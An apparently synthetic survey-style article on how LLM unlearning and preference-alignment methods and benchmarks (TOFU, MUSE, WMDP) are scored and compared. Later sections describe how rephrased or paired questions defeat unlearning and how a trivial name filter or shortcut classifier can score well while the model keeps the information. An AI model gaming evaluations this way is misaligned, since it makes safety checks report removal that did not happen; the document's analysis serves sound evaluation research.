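# Common measures for comparing unlearning and alignment methods in large language models

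## Unlearning, alignment and the parts of a comparison

Machine unlearning means removing something a model acquired in training, such as the influence of particular documents, a body of knowledge or a habit of behaviour. Alignment is the broader effort to make a model's answers fit what people want. It is usually done through preference training, in which people choose the better of two answers and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen ones. Both start from a trained large language model, a neural network that writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Most unlearning and alignment methods then adjust the network's weights.

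In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) cite several reasons for unlearning: privacy laws in the European Union and California that support deletion on request, models that reproduce text from copyrighted books, and the worry that a biology assistant could help someone build a weapon.

Preference training instead selects among things a model can already say, and it doesn't require the model to lose any knowledge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should be aware of the misconception, but its developers don't want the model to state it as true in half its answers.

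### The models and the data

The *original model* has trained on all the data. The *forget set* holds the examples whose influence or content a method must remove, and the *retain set* holds the examples on which the model should behave as before. The method turns the original model into the *unlearned model*. Ideally, researchers would compare the unlearned model with the *retrained reference*, a model that never trained on the forget set.

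*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the strict definition of exact unlearning. The weights of the unlearned model must follow the same probability distribution as the weights of retrained models, so matching answers on a finite list of prompts is not enough. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data yield slightly different models.

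Developers can rarely afford to retrain. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters, and every new deletion request could require another run. An older method splits the data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so that only the sub-models trained on the deleted data need retraining, but developers have to set this up before training starts. Xu and colleagues also point out that a fact or skill may come from records that nobody can identify, which leaves no definite forget set to exclude when retraining.

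In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by testing only facts learned in fine-tuning. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned existing models on the whole collection. A second copy, fine-tuned without 2, 10 or 20 of these authors, serves as the retrained reference. Making it takes little compute, because only the fine-tuning has to run again. It has also never seen the removed authors, since they appear nowhere in the earlier training data. A fact scattered over an unknown number of web pages is a harder case, and success on TOFU may not carry over to it.

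### How unlearning methods work

Most methods fine-tune the original model on a loss, the number that training pushes down, with two parts. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, write it as

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights. The first term falls as the model does worse on the target. The second rises when the model changes in ways it should not, and λ sets how much that counts.

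*Gradient ascent* uses only the first term. It raises the model's prediction error on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers the error on the text it uses. *Gradient difference* adds the ordinary prediction error on the retain set as the second term, so training raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

Both run into trouble because prediction error has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues show that a passage keeps changing the weights about as much as before, even after the model has stopped predicting it. In their TOFU runs, forgetting under gradient ascent improved briefly and then got worse, while the model's general ability dropped towards zero and its answers turned to gibberish. The researchers call this catastrophic collapse.

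Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, work on activations instead, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally as it reads. On hazardous text, the forgetting term pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a target. On harmless text, the retaining term holds them close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. Li and colleagues describe a version named CUT, whose target lies in the direction of a "novice" prompt and away from an "expert" one. Later papers credit the same work with *RMU* (representation misdirection for unlearning), which uses a fixed random direction. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, write its forgetting term, up to a constant, as

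L_forget = average of ‖z − c·u‖²

with z the activations at each token of the forget set, u a random vector of length one and c a scale. At the minimum every forget-set token looks the same to the layers above.

### How preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins by fine-tuning a model on good example answers. The model then writes two answers to each prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. Developers use these preferences to train a *reward model* r, which gives any answer a score. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, people are equally likely to prefer either answer.

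In the last stage, reinforcement learning changes the language model so as to maximise

average reward − β · KL(model ‖ reference)

The reference here is the model before this stage, whereas unlearning uses a retrained model as its reference. KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

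Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Write ρ(y) for the probability that the current model gives an answer y, divided by the probability the reference gave it. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best possible model under the RLHF objective satisfies

r(y) = β log ρ(y) + a term that depends only on the prompt

When two answers to one prompt meet, the prompt term cancels. The language model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward, and training minimises

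L_DPO = −average of log σ( β log ρ(preferred) − β log ρ(rejected) )

This raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) comes straight out of this formula. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a forget set resembles a preference dataset with half of it missing: every entry supplies an answer to reject and none supplies an answer to prefer. They deleted the preferred term and, with a constant in front, were left with

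L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log( 1 + ρ(y)^β )

Unlike the gradient-ascent loss, the NPO loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient also shrinks relative to gradient ascent's as an answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, it is about 2% as large once the answer's probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value. As β approaches zero, this difference disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

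Here the retaining term protects ability and also affects forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues varied its weight from 0 to 5 in a run that removed a tenth of TOFU, forgetting improved up to a weight of about 2 and then got worse. They guess that the retaining term preserves sentence patterns, which a retrained model would also have, while the NPO term removes the facts.

### Where the two families meet

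A developer who wants a model to stop giving harmful answers can use alignment, by collecting preferences and running RLHF, or unlearning, by putting the harmful answers in a forget set. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue for unlearning when money is short, because getting bad answers from users and testers costs far less than writing good ones. They aim for output as far as possible from the bad answer and explicitly give up the goal of matching a retrained model.

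Li and colleagues are motivated to study unlearning by the opposite concern. They argue that an attacker can bypass a model's refusals but cannot extract knowledge the model lacks.

The names of methods can blur the difference between unlearning and alignment. One of TOFU's unlearning baselines is called "preference optimization" but uses no preferences. Maini and colleagues found the real DPO loss unstable on their task, so they fine-tuned the model to say that it doesn't know. Removing bad answers is also not the same as learning good ones. When Feng and colleagues unlearned groups of 32 bad examples at a time, some of the groups made the model worse on a measure of human preference.

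Unlearning and alignment therefore use overlapping methods but define success differently. Unlearning, in its strict form, aims to remove something specified from the model, while preference training aims to produce the answers that people would choose. A reward model scores only the answer, not what the weights still contain.

### One question about a private person

Maini and colleagues imagine a private individual who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and would like a model to forget her. If the article said her father was a florist and a user asked the model what he did for a living, the same reply could pass one standard and fail another.

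| Reply | Removal, judged against a retrained reference | Stopping the unwanted output | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He was a florist" | Fails, unless the reference would guess it as often | Fails | Depends on whether the judges value accuracy or privacy more |
| A refusal | Unproven: the fact may still be there | Succeeds | Likely to win where judges put privacy first |
| An invented job | Succeeds if the reference guesses in the same way | The leak stops, but the model now states a falsehood | Likely to lose to an honest refusal |
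| Nonsense | Fails | Succeeds | Loses to almost anything readable |
| The reply of a model that never saw the article | Succeeds | Succeeds, barring a lucky guess | Earns no credit for its origin |

Refusals are hard to interpret as evidence of unlearning. Maini and colleagues ask how anyone could tell whether a model that always declines to answer still has the information. Xu and colleagues state that refusal alone does not establish removal. This problem does not arise in preference training, where a polite refusal may be exactly what the judges wanted.

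Unlearning researchers disagree about whether nonsense and invented answers count as success. Yao and colleagues accept unreadable strings and prefer no answer to a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues tolerate gibberish only if the whole aim is to block bad output. They count NPO's fluent but incorrect answers in its favour, because a model that had never read the article to be forgotten would still write sentences. I think both positions are defensible, but that it would be a mistake to mix them in one table of results.

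The unlearning method also affects what kind of wrong answer the model gives. Shkabrii and colleagues use the example of a TOFU author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If RMU drives every forget-set token to the same point, the later layers cannot distinguish the two parents, and the model has to give both the same job or no job. Their method, PINT, requires only that the activations carry no information about the next word, so the model may give the father's job as actor and the mother's as professor of literature.

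### What every comparison has to settle

The first choice in a comparison is the target, the score a model should get after unlearning. On some benchmarks, Shkabrii and colleagues find the target by testing a reference model retrained without the data to be forgotten. On others they know it beforehand. WMDP's questions have four options, for example, so a model without the knowledge should score 25% by guessing. Someone who only wants to stop harmful answers needs neither kind of target.

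The next part of a comparison is the forgetting score, which is any number meant to measure how much of the target is gone. This score may not match the model's behaviour. In a gradient-ascent run by Yao and colleagues, the prediction error on harmful examples had risen to about 60 after some 200 batches, which suggests thorough forgetting, but the model still gave harmful answers. It stopped giving them only at around 1,000 batches, when it produced blank space.

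Sampling matters because a model can give many answers to one question. Maini and colleagues compare texts using the greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at every step. They warn that this answer can become wrong while the true answer stays as probable as before. A tester who samples repeatedly may then still get the true answer.

How much ability a model appears to retain after unlearning depends on which subjects are tested. Li and colleagues found that after CUT, a model performed almost as well as before in college biology but much worse in virology. A test of general knowledge would have missed most of the loss in virology.

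Last, a comparison needs a rule for ranking methods that forget and retain by different amounts, including a rule for when to stop each one. Zhang and colleagues plot every method at the epoch where its forgetting score peaks. When the task was to forget 1% of TOFU, gradient ascent's score peaked at the sixth training step and then declined drastically, so the same run looks far worse if measured at the end. Shkabrii and colleagues compare whole trade-off curves for this reason, and Xu and colleagues want researchers to declare the pass marks before judging success.

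## Why results from different unlearning tasks do not compare

In 2023 Yao and colleagues tested the same methods on three tasks: stopping harmful answers, removing a copyrighted book, and reducing hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. Their three results tables have almost the same columns, but the forgetting scores can't be compared across tables because the score means something different in each.

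For harmful answers, the researchers asked dangerous questions and counted the replies that a moderation classifier flagged. For copyright, they fine-tuned each model on the first Harry Potter book, prompted it with 200 characters of the text and compared the next 200 characters it generated with the original. They counted a leak when the BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, was more than a tenth of the average score among sentences sampled from the book. For hallucination, they asked questions that came with both a correct and a false answer, and measured how similar each reply was to both with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare texts. They counted a hallucination if the reply's similarity to the false answer was 10% higher than to the correct one.

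These are their results for Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, on prompts that resembled the forget set but were not in it.

| Task | What adds to the count | Before unlearning | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | The classifier flags the reply | 51.5% | 1% |
| Copyright | BLEU passes the threshold | 81% | 0% |
| Hallucination | The reply is closer to the false answer by the 10% margin | 45.5% | 8.5% |

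Yao and colleagues took the higher rate for hallucination as a sign that hallucination is harder to unlearn. That conclusion doesn't follow from the rates, because nobody knows how low the rate for each task can go.

Gradient ascent left the model in much the same state in the copyright and hallucination runs. Only about 1% of the tokens in its replies were distinct, which is consistent with a single character repeated over and over. Such a string shares no phrases with Harry Potter, so its BLEU score is near zero. Its BERTScore similarity to each of the two answers is still above zero, and by chance the similarity to the false answer will sometimes be higher by more than the margin. The 8.5% may therefore be the test's baseline for meaningless output rather than a sign of false beliefs. Scoring a model that prints only one character would show whether it is.

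Dividing each reduction by its starting rate doesn't make the results comparable. By that measure, gradient ascent removed 98% of the harmful answers, all the leaks and 81% of the hallucinations. But if 8.5% is the lowest possible hallucination rate, it removed all the hallucinations too.

The copyright measure can also count text that isn't in the book as leaked. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, on unrelated books, its leak rate on unseen passages rose from 20% to 76%. They attribute the rise to the model writing longer, made-up sentences about Harry Potter. In a footnote, they also state that a reply consisting mostly of one repeated character counts as a leak. Taken literally, this rule would change the 0% in the table to nearly 100%, so they presumably meant that such replies don't count as leaks.

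All of this met the standards of the time, when few researchers had tried unlearning on language models. Yao and colleagues wrote that its success had to depend on context, and they ended by asking for a unified and comprehensive evaluation framework.

### How TOFU, MUSE and WMDP differ

Shared benchmarks came soon afterwards. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, list TOFU, WMDP and MUSE as the most cited benchmarks. A shared dataset lets researchers compare two methods on the same task, but it doesn't help them compare results between tasks, because each benchmark defines forgetting differently.

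| | TOFU | MUSE | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model should forget | 1%, 5% or 10% of 200 invented authors | News articles and copyrighted books | Expert knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks |
| Did the researchers train it in first? | Yes, by fine-tuning | Yes, by fine-tuning | No, they use ready-made models |
| Retrained reference | Yes, from fine-tuning without the chosen authors | Feasible in the same way | None |
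| Success on the target | The model behaves like the reference | No verbatim recall, no knowledge of the content and no sign that the text was in the training data | Accuracy on four-option questions falls to about 25% |
| What should survive | Other invented authors, real authors, world facts | General usefulness | Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects |

WMDP uses ready-made models, so it has no retrained reference and instead measures what the model can answer. Xu and colleagues add that it tests only whether a model can answer questions about hazardous subjects, which is quite different from testing harmful action.

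Suppose a method makes a model produce gibberish whenever the target comes up. The method passes on WMDP, because accuracy falls to the level of guessing. It should fail on TOFU, because the retrained reference still writes sensible sentences. Its results on MUSE could be mixed. The gibberish contains no verbatim text or knowledge, but behaviour so unlike that of a model trained without the data can reveal that the data was there. Xu and colleagues describe a similar case on TOFU, where gradient difference suppressed the target strongly but scored lower on privacy because the model had moved too far from the reference.

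Scores for retained knowledge are also hard to compare. In the original WMDP results, RMU lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the hazardous biology questions, while its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. This counts as damage because methods tested on WMDP are supposed to retain virology. But a model that had lost its dangerous knowledge of viruses might well do worse on a virology exam, and without a retrained reference we can't tell how much worse it should do.

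### Methods and metrics that stay with one benchmark

Results for an unlearning method often come only from the benchmark its inventors chose. Zhang and colleagues showed NPO's advantage on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-Chat, while the evidence for RMU came from WMDP with Zephyr-7B. These results don't show which method is better, because they differ in the unlearning target, the model and the metric.

Dorna and colleagues give several examples of this. RMU's inventors introduced it only for WMDP. A method called UNDIAL had no implementation on TOFU, MUSE or WMDP. NPO had implementations on both TOFU and MUSE, but they used different formulations, so the same name could refer to different methods. Metrics also differed. MUSE included membership inference tests, which try to work out whether a text was in the training data, but TOFU did not.

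In response, they combined methods, metrics and benchmarks in one code library, which they released in March 2025 and later extended to nine unlearning methods, sixteen metrics and all three benchmarks. Researchers can now run MUSE's privacy test on TOFU, or RMU on a task it wasn't designed for. This removes much of the accidental fragmentation for people who use the library.

Xu and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to August 2026, list fifteen benchmarks and ways of building them, with targets that range from single facts to whole domains. Some are meant to make methods easier to compare. The LUME suite compares methods across three tasks, and the SemEval Task 4 competition gave entrants the same models and tracks. But Xu and colleagues conclude that differences in where the target came from, what the model knew, what access the method had and how researchers tested the method still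 limit any ranking.

Lizzo and Heck's January 2026 overview covers unlearning methods that were tested on different tasks. They report good retention on TOFU and MUSE for contrastive decoding, which steers a model's output with helper models. A method that generates its own forget set did nearly as well as using expert-curated data in biosecurity and fiction. The evidence for splitting training data into shards comes largely from image classification and tabular data. Even if all these results are sound, they give no basis for ranking the three methods.

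### Two problems under one name

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different problems, so better coordination alone would not make their results comparable.

Let D be the training data and S the forget set. In their terms, *untraining* means producing a model that looks as if it had trained on D without S. They reserve *unlearning* for a more ambitious goal. Let S_full be all the examples in D that show some behaviour or concept, of which S may be only a sample. An unlearning method is given S but should produce a model that looks as if it had trained on D without any of S_full, so it has to generalise from the examples in S.

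The usual formal definition of unlearning turns out to describe untraining. It says that for every set R of possible weights

P(retrained model falls in R) ≤ e^ε · P(unlearned model falls in R) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the two apart, and when both are zero this is exact unlearning. S_full appears nowhere in it.

How much the two goals differ depends on how strongly the model relies on the particular examples in S. Triantafillou and colleagues use a score from earlier work on memorisation:

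mem(x) = P(model gets x right, having trained on x) − P(model gets x right, having trained without x)

If a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "chair", a model will give that label only if it trained on that photograph. The photograph's memorisation score is therefore high, and untraining it should make the label disappear. A typical cat photograph has a score near zero because the model learns the same thing from other cat photographs. Untraining it should change almost nothing, so a method that left the model unchanged would succeed. The same method would fail completely if the goal were to stop the model from recognising cats.

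This distinction changes how to read Yao and colleagues' copyright result. Their "unseen" passages were parts of Harry Potter that the model had trained on but that were not in the forget set. They counted a 0% leak rate on these passages as successful generalisation, which it is for a publisher who wants the whole book removed. But a model retrained on everything except the forget set would still have trained on the unseen passages, and would probably still leak them at about the original rate of 81%. If the goal is untraining, the method therefore removed far too much.

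The unlearning task also determines which metrics make sense. Membership inference suits a person who wants her records removed from a model, because it tests for traces of those records. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that it is the wrong test for dangerous behaviour, because it may find no trace of the examples in the forget set even though the model keeps what it learned from similar examples elsewhere. They also argue that whether a method must meet all of MUSE's criteria, which cover verbatim text, knowledge and privacy, depends on the problem.

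WMDP falls on the unlearning side of Triantafillou and colleagues' division between unlearning and untraining, and its 25% accuracy target fits that reading. For untraining, that target might be too strict, since a model that had never read the hazardous articles could still work out some answers from ordinary biology. In TOFU, each invented author appears only in that author's own questions and answers, so the forget set contains every example about the authors to be forgotten. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the two goals coincide when the forget set, S, equals the full set of relevant examples, S_full. A good TOFU score therefore can't show whether a method would generalise from a partial forget set.

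There is some evidence that methods fail when they move from one problem to the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which algorithms that worked adequately when the forget set held all the corrupted examples failed catastrophically when it held only some of them. Another group found that after gradient ascent or NPO, a model no longer produced the exact answer it was meant to forget but could still give the same information in other words. Whether this is a defect of NPO depends on whether its users wanted to remove the information or only the exact wording.

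Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the existing labels "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" do not remove the need for new terms, because it is unclear whether these labels describe what goes into a method or what comes out. Giving a method a few data points can change nothing, remove those points or remove a whole concept. To the stronger objection that new terms are unnecessary if every paper states its problem clearly, Triantafillou and colleagues answer that common terms would help people share findings across papers.

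Researchers may not agree on common terms soon. Thaker and colleagues also want to separate the two problems, but they assign the words the other way round. They would use "unlearning" only for removing the influence of specific training data, and "censorship" or "alignment" for suppressing a general topic. Someone who had read both papers could not tell which problem a claim of successful unlearning referred to. A paper can avoid this confusion by naming its reference model (D without S or D without S_full), whichever term it uses.

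Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that even their definition works only where S_full is a sensible set. A general skill such as detecting edges in images comes from so many examples that excluding them is hardly meaningful. The researchers also acknowledge that forget sets for language models may contain text that was never in the training data. Yao and colleagues' harmful answers were, by design, not in the training data.

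### What a standard should fix and what it should leave alone

Xu and colleagues use examples to show why a comparison should state what the researchers wanted removed, which parts of the system they counted, and how the requests arrived.

ToolDelete is a method that makes a model lose its trained ability to use selected software tools. In one test, performance with the deleted tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while performance with the others stayed at about 73. This is good evidence about the model, but not about information that earlier tool calls left in files or messages. In another study, researchers deleted records from the memory of an AI agent, a model that keeps notes between tasks. Deleting only the raw records left a leakage score of 0.20 because summaries of them survived. Deleting the summaries as well brought the score to zero. The model's weights never changed. Comparing that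 zero with NPO's effect on answer probabilities would make no sense, because the two numbers measure information stored in different places.

The timing of unlearning requests matters because real requests don't arrive all at once. A method that removes ten authors from a model in a single run may behave differently when it removes them one at a time, since later updates can bring back earlier targets or gradually reduce the model's general ability. Xu and colleagues want researchers to report the order of the requests, any overlap between them and when they tested the model.

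A standard should remove differences between studies that carry no information about forgetting. Two papers that compare NPO with RMU should use the same formulation of each method, the same starting model, the same tuning effort and the same way of drawing answers. They should also check that the model knew the target beforehand, because otherwise a model that never held a fact gets a perfect score for forgetting it. Yao and colleagues' three tasks suggest that papers should also publish the scores of the original model and of an output that plainly contains nothing, so that readers can at least tell whether a result of 8.5% is high.

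Other differences come from the tasks themselves, and a standard that removed them would do harm. These include the choice of reference model and whether a refusal counts as success. Counting refusals as success may be right for a chatbot that should withhold information about weapons, but wrong for a person who wants proof of deletion.

Unlearning tasks also differ in the attacker a method is meant to resist. Thaker and colleagues complain that most unlearning papers never specify one. An attacker might only ask ordinary questions through a website, or might download the weights and train them further. One who kept a copy of the model from before the unlearning could compare the two versions. Some researchers recommend testing every method against every known attack. Thaker and colleagues object that this penalises a method for failing at something it was never built to do, and that a method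 which resists stronger attacks may reasonably lose more general ability. They add that a paper's choice of attacker should still be realistic, since limiting who can download the weights is easier than limiting what people ask.

A common score is therefore useful only for comparing results that share a target, a reference and a kind of attacker, and researchers should agree on one for those cases. Across targets, they can use the same procedure and report results in the same way, but a single number such as "90% forgotten" would hide the choices of target, reference and attacker it depends on.

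### When small changes to the questions alter the verdict

A common score can mislead even on a single benchmark. Thaker and colleagues tested this by making harmless changes to the questions in TOFU and WMDP. They assumed the weakest attacker they could justify, a user who asks coherent English questions about the benchmark's subject.

Each question in TOFU concerns one author. Thaker and colleagues paired the questions so that a single prompt asked about one author from the forget set and one from the retain set. One prompt gave the birth dates of a writer born in Astana and a writer born in Accra, and asked for their names. The retrained model, which was not trained on the writer from Astana, failed to name that writer but named the one from Accra, as it should.

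The unlearned models failed to block a question about the forget set while answering a question about a retained author in the same prompt. TOFU's "preference optimization" baseline, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know, refused the whole prompt. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to recognise questions about the forget set and then scrambles the model's internal representation of them. The classifier labelled the pair harmless, so the model answered both questions correctly, including the one it was supposed to block. Over the full set of pairs, both methods usually erred towards refusal, and their scores on the retained authors dropped sharply. Gradient ascent scored lower than either of them on single questions, but its scores hardly changed when the questions came in pairs. A ranking based on TOFU's own questions, which are asked singly, would not show that gradient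 ascent was more dependable in this respect.

For WMDP, they changed only the retained questions, not the hazardous ones. In each ordinary MMLU question, they replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the text used for unlearning. They first dropped questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct. The change should make questions no harder, and if anything easier. The original Zephyr-7B did generally improve, but after RMU, accuracy fell by nearly 30% in college biology and by 28% across MMLU. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than random guessing in every subject they reported.

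RMU's design may explain this. A single hazardous term in one answer option may be enough to push the model's activations towards a random direction and disrupt how it processes the whole question. A user who mentions the virus in passing in a harmless question could run into the same fault.

All tests of language models are brittle, and rewording questions shifts scores everywhere. This explains much less of the WMDP result, because the control showed that the same change helped the model before unlearning and hurt it afterwards. Thaker and colleagues also point out that an unstable score is a nuisance on a test of general ability, but can mean that someone's data leaks when the aim is privacy.

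Thaker and colleagues then showed that a method can score well by doing very little. Nearly every TOFU question or its answer contains the author's full name, so they wrote a filter that searches the question and answer for names in the forget set and, if it finds one, replaces the response with an apology. With 1% or 5% of the authors to forget, it blocked every question about them and no others. With 10%, it caught 99.7%, missing one entry that gave only a surname. The underlying model still contained all the information. They concede that a fixed apology doesn't match a retrained model, which is TOFU's official standard, but the filter would score very well on any measure that counts only refusals and correct answers.

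ECO's result on WMDP had a similar weakness in the first version of its paper. The test software puts a line before each question naming its topic, and for retained topics this line tends to include the word "college". ECO's classifier had learned to rely on that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

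They also trained a classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions to screen prompts without changing the model. On the other half, accuracy on hazardous biology was 31.7%, about the same as RMU's 31.2%, and accuracy on virology stayed at 49.4%, whereas RMU had cut it to 25.9%. The classifier was much weaker on cybersecurity. The same kind of classifier did no better than chance when they trained it instead on the articles that WMDP supplies for the purpose, because scraped articles look nothing like multiple-choice questions.

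These experiments cover a handful of methods, and Thaker and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit any one of them. Li and colleagues, who built the WMDP benchmark, had also warned that testing on it alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Thaker and colleagues nevertheless found several papers that tested only on WMDP.

Thaker and colleagues recommend mostly practical repairs, such as using several question formats, holding some back until the final test, and fully specifying the forget set. Newer benchmarks partly meet these recommendations. DUSK, as described in the survey by Xu and colleagues, uses overlapping documents so that researchers can separate what only the forget set contains from what the retained documents also say. ORT tests the same knowledge in varied forms to expose methods that respond to the wording. Neither would necessarily detect a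 filter whose designer had already seen the questions, so Thaker and colleagues also want reviewers to ask whether a method could work on other questions.

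## How forgetting is scored

A forgetting score reduces a model's behaviour on the target to a number. Some scores use the probabilities the model assigns to an answer, while others use the text it writes or the option it picks from a list.

An invented biography question shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the forget set contains the question "Where was the novelist Mira Solheim born?" with the answer "The novelist Mira Solheim was born in Bergen in 1961." The answer has ten words, and for simplicity we count each word as one token.

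### Scores that need only the forget set

*Answer probability* measures how likely the model finds the correct answer. *Replay What Matters* (2026) gives TOFU's version as

P(a | q)^(1/|a|)

where q is the question, a the answer and |a| its length in tokens. The exponent corrects for length, which Maini and colleagues call a standard trick. Without it, a model that gave every token a probability of 0.95 would score 0.60 on a ten-token answer and 0.006 on a hundred-token one. With it, the model scores 0.95 on both. *Perplexity* carries the same information. With the same length correction it is 1 divided by the answer probability, so a low perplexity means that the model expects the answer.

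An answer's probability can stay high even when the model no longer predicts the one token that matters. If an unlearned model gives "Bergen" a probability of 0.01 in a ten-token answer and each of the other nine tokens 0.95, the answer still scores 0.60.

*ROUGE-L recall* looks at what the model writes:

ROUGE-L recall = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the correct answer

The longest common subsequence is the longest list of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the model replies "The novelist Mira Solheim was born in Lisbon in 1961", nine of the ten words in the correct answer match and it scores 0.9. If it replies "She was born in Bergen", only four match and it scores 0.4. The wrong answer scores more than twice as high as the right one. Dorna and colleagues warn that a model can score well by matching parts of the answer that have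 nothing to do with the fact in question.

*Exact memorisation* goes through the answer y one token at a time:

EM = (number of tokens the model predicts correctly) / |y|

For each prediction, the tester supplies the question and all the true tokens before that point, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. A high value means the model can follow the original text closely. But every token again counts the same, so getting only the birthplace wrong lowers the value by just 0.1.

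*Extraction strength* asks how much of the answer the tester has to give away:

ES = 1 − k/|y|

*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses extraction strength to measure memorisation. The tester finds the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model, always taking its most likely next token, completes the rest of the answer exactly. Extraction strength is the fraction of the answer's tokens that the tester did not have to supply, so a high value means strong memorisation. For a ten-token answer, it is 0.7 if the tester must supply three tokens and 0.2 if eight.

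Three invented models give these results:

| | Original model | Unlearned model | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | She was born in Bergen. | The novelist Mira Solheim was born in Lisbon in 1961. | The novelist Mira Solheim was born in Oslo in 1958. |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Extraction strength | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |

The original model can give the birthplace but would word the answer differently. It would start with "She" instead of "The" and follow "The novelist" with "was". These two mismatches lower its exact memorisation to 0.8. Given "The novelist Mira", it completes the sentence. The unlearned model matches the wording up to the birthplace but fails to produce "Bergen", so the tester has to supply the text through that word. Its remaining 0.2 comes from "in 1961", which it can still produce and the reference model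 can't.

Only extraction strength falls after unlearning in this example, but it has its own weakness. If the original model got Bergen right but put the birth in 1962, the tester would have to supply all ten tokens. The model's extraction strength would be zero, even though it would answer correctly when asked where Solheim was born. The score measures whether a model can reproduce a text, and a model may be able to state a fact without being able to do that. Wang and colleagues still recommend extraction strength because it was the most robust measure when they attacked unlearned models.

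### Scores that use a retrained reference

TOFU's *truth ratio* tries to isolate the fact from the wording by comparing wrong answers with the right one:

R = average of P(wrong answer | q)^(1/length) / P(paraphrased correct answer | q)^(1/length)

The wrong answers keep the sentence structure but change the fact. Paraphrasing the correct answer keeps a model from getting credit merely for the wording it was trained on. Suppose the wrong answers name Oslo, Trondheim and Lisbon, and every model gives them length-corrected probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.3. The truth ratio divides this average by the probability of the correct paraphrase. If the original model gives the paraphrase 0.9 and the retrained reference gives it 0.3, their ratios are 0.33 and 1. An unlearned model that gives it only 0.05 has a ratio of 6, because it assigns Bergen a much lower probability than a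 model never trained on Solheim would.

*Forget quality* compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the reference over the whole forget set. It uses the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value t, the test takes the share of questions on which each model's ratio is at most t, and then finds the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over t of |F_unlearned(t) − F_retrained(t)|

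Forget quality is the p-value of this gap, the probability that a gap at least as large would arise by chance if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means the test found no difference between the models. Some papers report the p-value's base-10 logarithm instead, so that 0 is the best result.

A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. Forgetting 1% of TOFU involves 40 questions, and a gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.4, which looks like success. Forgetting 10% involves 400 questions, and the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. A method can therefore appear to do much worse on the larger task even though its distance from the reference hasn't changed.

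*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality also changes significantly depending on whether the tester uses the original correct answers or paraphrases. Papers also compute the truth ratio differently. The formula above uses the arithmetic mean of the wrong answers' probabilities, while *Replay What Matters* uses the geometric mean, which lowers the ratio for the Solheim reference from 1 to 0.76.

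When Maini and colleagues checked the test, they wanted a random model, which has learned nothing, to pass on the forget set. This is reasonable because such a model doesn't know the invented authors, but a high forget quality therefore doesn't show that a model still writes sensible sentences, even though the reference model does. For this reason, TOFU also reports *model utility*, the harmonic mean of nine scores. These are answer probability, ROUGE-L recall and truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, real authors and world facts. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) explains that the truth ratio is reversed here so that higher is better. *TULIP* (2026) uses "model utility" for an average of ROUGE-L recall alone.

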